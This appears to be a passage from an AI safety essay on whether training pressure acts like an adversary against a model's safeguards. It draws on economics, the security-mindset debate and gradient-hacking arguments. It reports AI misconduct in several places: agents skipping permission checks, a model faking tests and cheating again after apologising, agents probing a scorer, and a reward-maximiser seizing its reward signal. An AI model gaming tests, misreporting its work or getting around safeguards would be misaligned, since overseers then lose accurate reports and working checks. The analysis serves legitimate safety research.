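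Human attackers are a poor stand-in for training pressure when the reward does not depend on whether a safeguard holds. Training then puts no pressure on the safeguard, so a long list of jailbreaks overstates the pressure. Training can still damage the safeguard through spillover, which a short list of jailbreaks can understate. The lack of correlation between input attacks and fine-tuning attacks suggests that resistance to jailbreakers does not reliably predict whether refusals will survive harmless fine-tuning like Guo and colleagues'.

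Ordinary users and routine maintenance are better comparisons. Ordinary users want a translation or a recipe and find a gap in a safeguard only by accident, at a rate that depends on how common the triggering requests are. Maintenance workers who rewire a building may disconnect a fire alarm without thinking about it. A sensible building manager tests the alarm afterward and spends little time asking what a burglar would do. The equivalent for a model is to repeat the same refusal tests after each stage of training, including those unrelated to safety.

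#### Workers paid for one of two tasks

Competition for a shared resource calls for a different comparison. An agent that skips its permission checks to finish more tasks resembles an employee who cuts corners. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a standard economic analysis of such employees, considers workers whose jobs include one task that the employer can measure and another that it can't. For example, a factory worker who both makes goods and looks after the machine may make more goods and neglect the machine if the employer pays by the piece.

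The effect of pay depends on how the two tasks interact. They are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly for the worker, and complements if it makes the other easier. Let s be the amount of care that the worker gives up for each extra unit of output (s is negative for complements). The employer's best piece rate is then

(value of output − s × value of care) ÷ (1 + risk term)

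where both values are for one extra unit, and the risk term is zero if the employer measures output exactly. Suppose a unit of output is worth 10, a unit of care is worth 4 and s is 0.5. With exact measurement, the best piece rate is 8. If care is worth 20, the best rate is 0, so the employer shouldn't pay for output at all, even though it can measure output perfectly. If the tasks are complements, with s at −0.5 and care worth 4, the best rate rises to 12, because paying for output brings extra care with it.

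Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine the extreme case in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. They assume that people are willing to do some work without extra pay. On a fixed wage, such a worker doesn't mind how the effort is split between the tasks and will split it as the employer wishes. Any piece rate for one task, however small, then moves all the effort to that task. If the job is worthless unless the other task is also done, a fixed wage is best.

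A model that checks its permissions out of habit resembles the worker on a fixed wage. The habit has no downside for the model until the developer rewards finished tasks, when the time spent checking begins to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives the same result for any attribute that the reward omits. The economic model adds the case of complements, in which the reward supports a safeguard that it omits. If checking permissions first saves an agent from errors that would spoil the task, rewarding finished tasks should make checking more common.

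Some of the remedies also apply to training. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating tasks, so that one worker makes goods and another maintains the machines. The separate checking program described earlier does the same for an agent. They also show that an employer can restrict what workers do instead of paying them to behave, which corresponds to making the checks compulsory. A fixed wage has no good equivalent, because a reward that is the same for every response produces no training. The closest a developer can come is to weaken the incentive with a larger KL penalty or a shorter run.

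Their evidence from real firms is mostly about contracts. For instance, they note that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and often come with close monitoring of quality. This fits the theory but doesn't show how quickly care declines when pay changes, so a developer can't use it to estimate how quickly a safeguard would erode.

Workers probably respond faster than a model in training would. They can see at once that time spent looking after the machine costs them money, whereas training can reinforce skipping the checks only after it has sampled some attempts that skip them. But workers may keep looking after a machine out of pride or fear of dismissal, and those who stop may start again within days if their employer returns to a fixed wage. A model that has learned to skip its checks will keep skipping them after the reward is gone, until someone trains it to check again.

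## Is it right to call training an adversary?

Training can damage a safeguard without anyone intending it, just as a worker who is paid only for output can neglect a machine until it wears out without being its enemy. Researchers who disagree about whether to call training an adversary are arguing partly about a word. They also disagree about whether developers should focus on building safeguards that could survive a hostile search or on designing rewards that don't produce one.

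### The security mindset

The case for calling training an adversary comes from computer security. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about designing software that people will attack. A security expert in the dialogue says that this takes a "security mindset", which has an easier part and a harder one. The easier part, which the expert calls "ordinary paranoia", is to imagine adversaries and prepare for what they might try. The expert warns that designers who have mastered only the easier part may overestimate their safety.

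*AI safety mindset*, an article on LessWrong, describes a security problem that ordinary paranoia could easily miss. Companies used to send emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, and assumed that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies, some of which contained bank statements and details of military bases. A company could have avoided the problem without foreseeing it if it had refused on principle to use an address it didn't control. The article recommends that AI developers likewise fix flaws that seem purely theoretical.

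The article also explains why security is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge designer has to find one design that stays up, but a cryptographer's design has to defeat every attack an opponent could think of, and many failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail. The article concedes that an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right, but it recommends similar scrutiny because strong optimization might expose a flaw that the designers weren't clever enough to foresee. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes the same point by comparing a badly built AI to a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them from the engineers.

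Training falls somewhere between the load on a bridge and an attacker trying to break a cipher. The safeguard has to withstand only the responses that the training run will sample and reward, not every possible attack. That is easier than what a cryptographer has to do, but the developer can't list those responses in advance.

### Can learning the truth break a safeguard?

*Where does adversarial pressure come from* uses an argument about false assumptions to try to justify the security mindset without assuming any hostile search. If all of a system's safety assumptions are true, including the assumption that they are sufficient, the system is safe however capable it becomes. If one is false, a better learner may expose the error. For example, a developer might delete dangerous material from the training data, and a capable learner might infer what is missing from the data that remains.

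The post prefers this argument to an older one, in which one part of an AI generates plans, another part evaluates them, and the generator eventually finds a bad plan that the evaluator approves. The post objects to the older argument because developers don't have to build a generator of all possible plans and could build one that stays close to past plans.

But a model can learn about a gap in a safeguard without being rewarded for using it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of knowing about a gap in its permission system, and an agent that knows about the gap uses it in one task out of 1,000. On average, the agent then uses the gap in one task out of 100,000. A better learner that is certain to know about the gap uses it in one task out of 1,000, a hundredfold increase even though nothing rewards it. If using the gap also earns an extra point of reward, training with β at 0.1 raises the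 share to about 96% of tasks at the optimum. Knowledge makes circumvention more common, but in this example the reward accounts for most of the increase.

A defender of the argument could reply that "no rewarded response gets past the safeguard" is also a safety assumption. When it is false, training both exposes the error and reinforces the responses that get past the safeguard. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it gave its agents tasks that they couldn't complete within their restrictions. So the argument is strongest when the false assumption is about the reward.

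The post's test for an adversarial situation is also too broad. Under it, a situation is adversarial if the developer would prefer a less powerful system. A driver with bad brakes would prefer a slower car, but the car isn't an adversary. A developer worried about spillover would likewise prefer smaller updates, so the test would count training as adversarial even when the reward doesn't favour the damage.

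### Pope's objections

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the comparison with computer security in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a response to a podcast interview. He argues that machine learning is much more forgiving than security. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, whereas reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. They can also add together the weight changes from several training runs to get a model that is good at several tasks.

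These examples show that models tolerate many changes that nobody aimed at a weak point. They are weaker evidence that models tolerate changes selected by a reward, because carefully chosen changes to a model's weights can do far more damage than random ones, as in the experiment Springer and colleagues cite.

Pope's better objection is that training contains no opponent who adapts. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But a technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep working, because gradient descent doesn't change its method to defeat the technique.

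Pope is right about gradient descent, but training does change the policy. Suppose a filter catches 99% of a model's harmful answers, and the answers it misses score one point more than those it catches. At the optimum with β at 0.2, the filter misses 60% of the harmful answers. With β at 0.1, it misses 99.6%, which is the collapse that Pope expects only from human attackers. If both kinds of answer score the same, the filter still misses only 1%. Pope's figure seems to describe whole training runs rather than single answers. His reasoning holds for runs, because if one run in a hundred produces a model with bad values, the next run is no more likely to do so.

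*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar distinction among "helper" systems, which help to train or oversee a main AI system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with the goal of training. The paper also warns that a main system that has become aware of its own situation might work against a helper even if doing so wouldn't increase its reward.

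Pope accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he denies that the possibility of a future one makes today's training adversarial. He says developers should aim not to create hostile systems, and he notes that Yudkowsky shares this aim but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

He also says that the security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children. He may be right, but a parent who pays a child for each finished homework sheet still has reason to check that the child did the work, since the child could get paid for sheets someone else finished.

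### What developers can inspect and change

Nora Belrose and Pope later argued in an essay, *AI is easy to control*, that developers have advantages over an AI that nobody has over a human enemy. According to *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply that quotes the essay at length, they say that developers control everything a model receives. They add that developers can repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the model's memory each time so that it can't adapt to the test, and can compute how to change each weight to get more of the behaviour they want.

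The reply accepts that developers can view all of a model's weights and train them directly, but says that explaining why a model wrote "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* likewise says there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them.

A developer can find out which way a reward pushes by comparing the scores of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, without understanding the weights. Belrose and Pope's argument is therefore stronger for rewards than for the inner workings of a model. It is weaker, as the reply points out, for a system that keeps learning while it works, because each experiment changes the system under test.

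Developers can still score only the cases they think of. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists failures by models whose developers fully controlled their training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, often cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when he caught it and then cheated again in places harder to spot.

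Such cases show that a developer can control the reward without foreseeing its effects. They don't show which rewards, if any, favoured the cheating. A developer who finds such a reward can replace it, but nobody can replace an attacker's aims.

### A model that doesn't look for flaws

Another objection to the security mindset is that a model with good values doesn't need perfect defences. Pope argues that extreme pain or starvation could make even a very moral person act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. What matters is whether a person or a model moves towards or away from situations that would break its values. He notes that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaks.

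The same reasoning applies to whatever evaluates a model's work. A bookkeeper who wants accurate accounts has no reason to study the auditor's blind spots, so a fairly careless auditor is good enough. But if the bookkeeper only wants to pass the audit, he has good reason to look for those blind spots, and the auditor has to improve as he gets better at finding them. On this view, developers need an evaluator that can withstand any search for its flaws only if they have built a model that aims at high evaluations instead of good work.

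This is a good argument about how a trained model chooses its actions, but the evaluator can also shape the model during training. If the evaluator supplies the reward, each update favours whatever it scores highly, whether or not the model was trying to score well. Similarly, an honest bookkeeper who gets a bonus because of an error in his own favour may drift into making more such errors.

Good motives still help, because they make such accidents rare. Suppose an agent that looks for flaws in its evaluator exploits one in a thousand attempts, while an agent that doesn't look stumbles into one in ten million. Over a million attempts, training would reinforce about a thousand exploits by the first agent, but there would be only a 10% chance of even one by the second. This benefit lasts only as long as the motives do, and developers can't assume that agents will have them. In METR's sample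 of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, nearly all had shown an interest in how the scorer worked.

### Room for things that earn no reward

Belrose and Pope also argue that the thoroughness of gradient descent is a reason to worry less about hidden goals. They say it makes a model less likely to be secretly planning to kill people, because it can take apart the circuitry behind such a plan and reuse it for something that improves performance.

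*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes this claim in more detail. It considers a part of a model that tries to steer training towards its own goal. Gradient descent calculates how much each weight contributes to the loss and adjusts all the weights at once. If one part of the model makes the output worse, the update weakens that part, its inputs and its connections to the output. The part can't protect itself by threatening to make the loss much worse later, because gradient descent responds only to the immediate effect of tiny changes to the weights.

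Conjecture acknowledges gaps in its argument. Developers often cap the size of gradients, which could protect a part with very large weights, and gradient descent can be slow to change anything in a flat region. The argument also covers only training on data that the model can't influence, which excludes reinforcement learning, where a model's responses help determine what it learns from next.

If gradient descent is this thorough, it should also be good at finding dishonest behaviour that earns a higher reward. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* apply this reasoning to whether a powerful model would "play the training game", meaning that it would do whatever earns the most reward rather than behave honestly. They argue that anyone who expects it not to is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient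 descent consistently falls short.

What does this imply for a safeguard that no reward supports? Let s be the strength of some habit or plan in the model, and let c be the reward that each unit of s costs on the training tasks. Then

change in s ∝ −c

The formula is the same for a murder plot and a habit of refusing. Training weakens either one if c is positive, and the gradient has no effect on it if c is zero. A plot that the model works on during every task has a positive c because it takes up reasoning that the model could have used for the task, and so does a habit of checking permissions before each action. But c is close to zero for a plot that stays dormant until some rare signal, or for a habit of refusing requests for poisons when no training prompt asks about them.

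Belrose and Pope's claim may go further than this formula, since they expect gradient descent to reuse the circuitry behind a dormant plot for something better. But the circuitry behind a dormant refusal would be just as available for reuse. A developer who relies on training to remove dormant plots therefore can't consistently assume that it will leave dormant safeguards intact.

The evidence so far suggests that a model's existing traits can often survive gradient descent. Most of Cho and colleagues' models kept most of their refusals. Guo and colleagues' models lost refusals, but these were easy enough to restore that whatever they depended on had probably survived. This is good news for safeguards, but it weakens the reassurance that training would remove hidden goals.

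The length of training matters too. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that nothing else supports shrinks over the run by a factor of

exp(−learning rate × decay × number of steps)

With a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, about 5% of an idle weight remains. With the same decay, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, 99.9% remains. A long first round of training could therefore remove much of what is idle, while a short later round would remove almost none of it. Developers usually add refusals late, so weight decay has little time to remove them, or any bad habit the model also picked up late.

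The developer can treat a safeguard differently from a murder plot by adding some safety examples to every round of training. The safeguard then earns reward, which makes c negative, and nobody would knowingly add examples that reward a murder plot.

### Hardening the safeguard or correcting the reward

It is fair to call training an adversary when the reward opposes the safeguard, because the policy then adapts to the safeguard much as an attacker would. The word is still misleading in one respect, because a developer can remove the pressure to get around the safeguard by correcting the reward, whereas an attacker who is blocked looks for another route.

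The security mindset leads to hardening, which means keeping designs simple, repairing flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and having outside experts try to break the result. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, treats this as especially serious for a very new kind of system, whose builders can't look up established good practice. Pope's advice is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". One reader of his post asked what would happen if somebody decided to reward them for it, but developers are more likely to do so by accident. If a developer judges 99.9% of 100,000 training tasks correctly, 100 tasks will still be wrong, and some of those may reward circumvention.

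How much harm they do depends on how soon the developer notices. In the earlier two-outcome example, a circumvention grew from 0.1% of attempts to 50% after about 70 updates. It appears in only 0.7% of attempts after 20 updates, but in 96% after 100. A developer who waits until then has to correct the reward and also either return to an earlier copy of the model or train the habit away.

Hardening gives the developer more time to run such checks. If a stronger safeguard makes the circumvention a thousand times rarer at the start, the developer gains about another 70 updates. That is a small gain for a thousandfold improvement, unless the circumvention becomes so rare that the run never samples it. Hardening is also the only one of the two remedies that works against hostile users after release, since the developer cannot control what those users want.

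If the reward is the same whether or not the safeguard works, there is no bad incentive to remove. Training can still damage the safeguard as a side effect. Making the safeguard harder to get around does little to prevent this, so regular tests and repairs matter more.

The security mindset may be most useful when a developer applies it to the reward. Two of the main examples in *AI safety mindset* do this. One concerns AIXI, a theoretical design for an AI that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would train it by controlling the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal than by doing what the programmers wanted.

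In the other example, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for getting better at compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. The article replies that the AI could score far higher by producing encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key. The data would look random until the key appeared, and would then compress to almost nothing. In both cases, somebody found the flaw without having to train a model. They asked how an AI could get the reward without doing what its designer intended.
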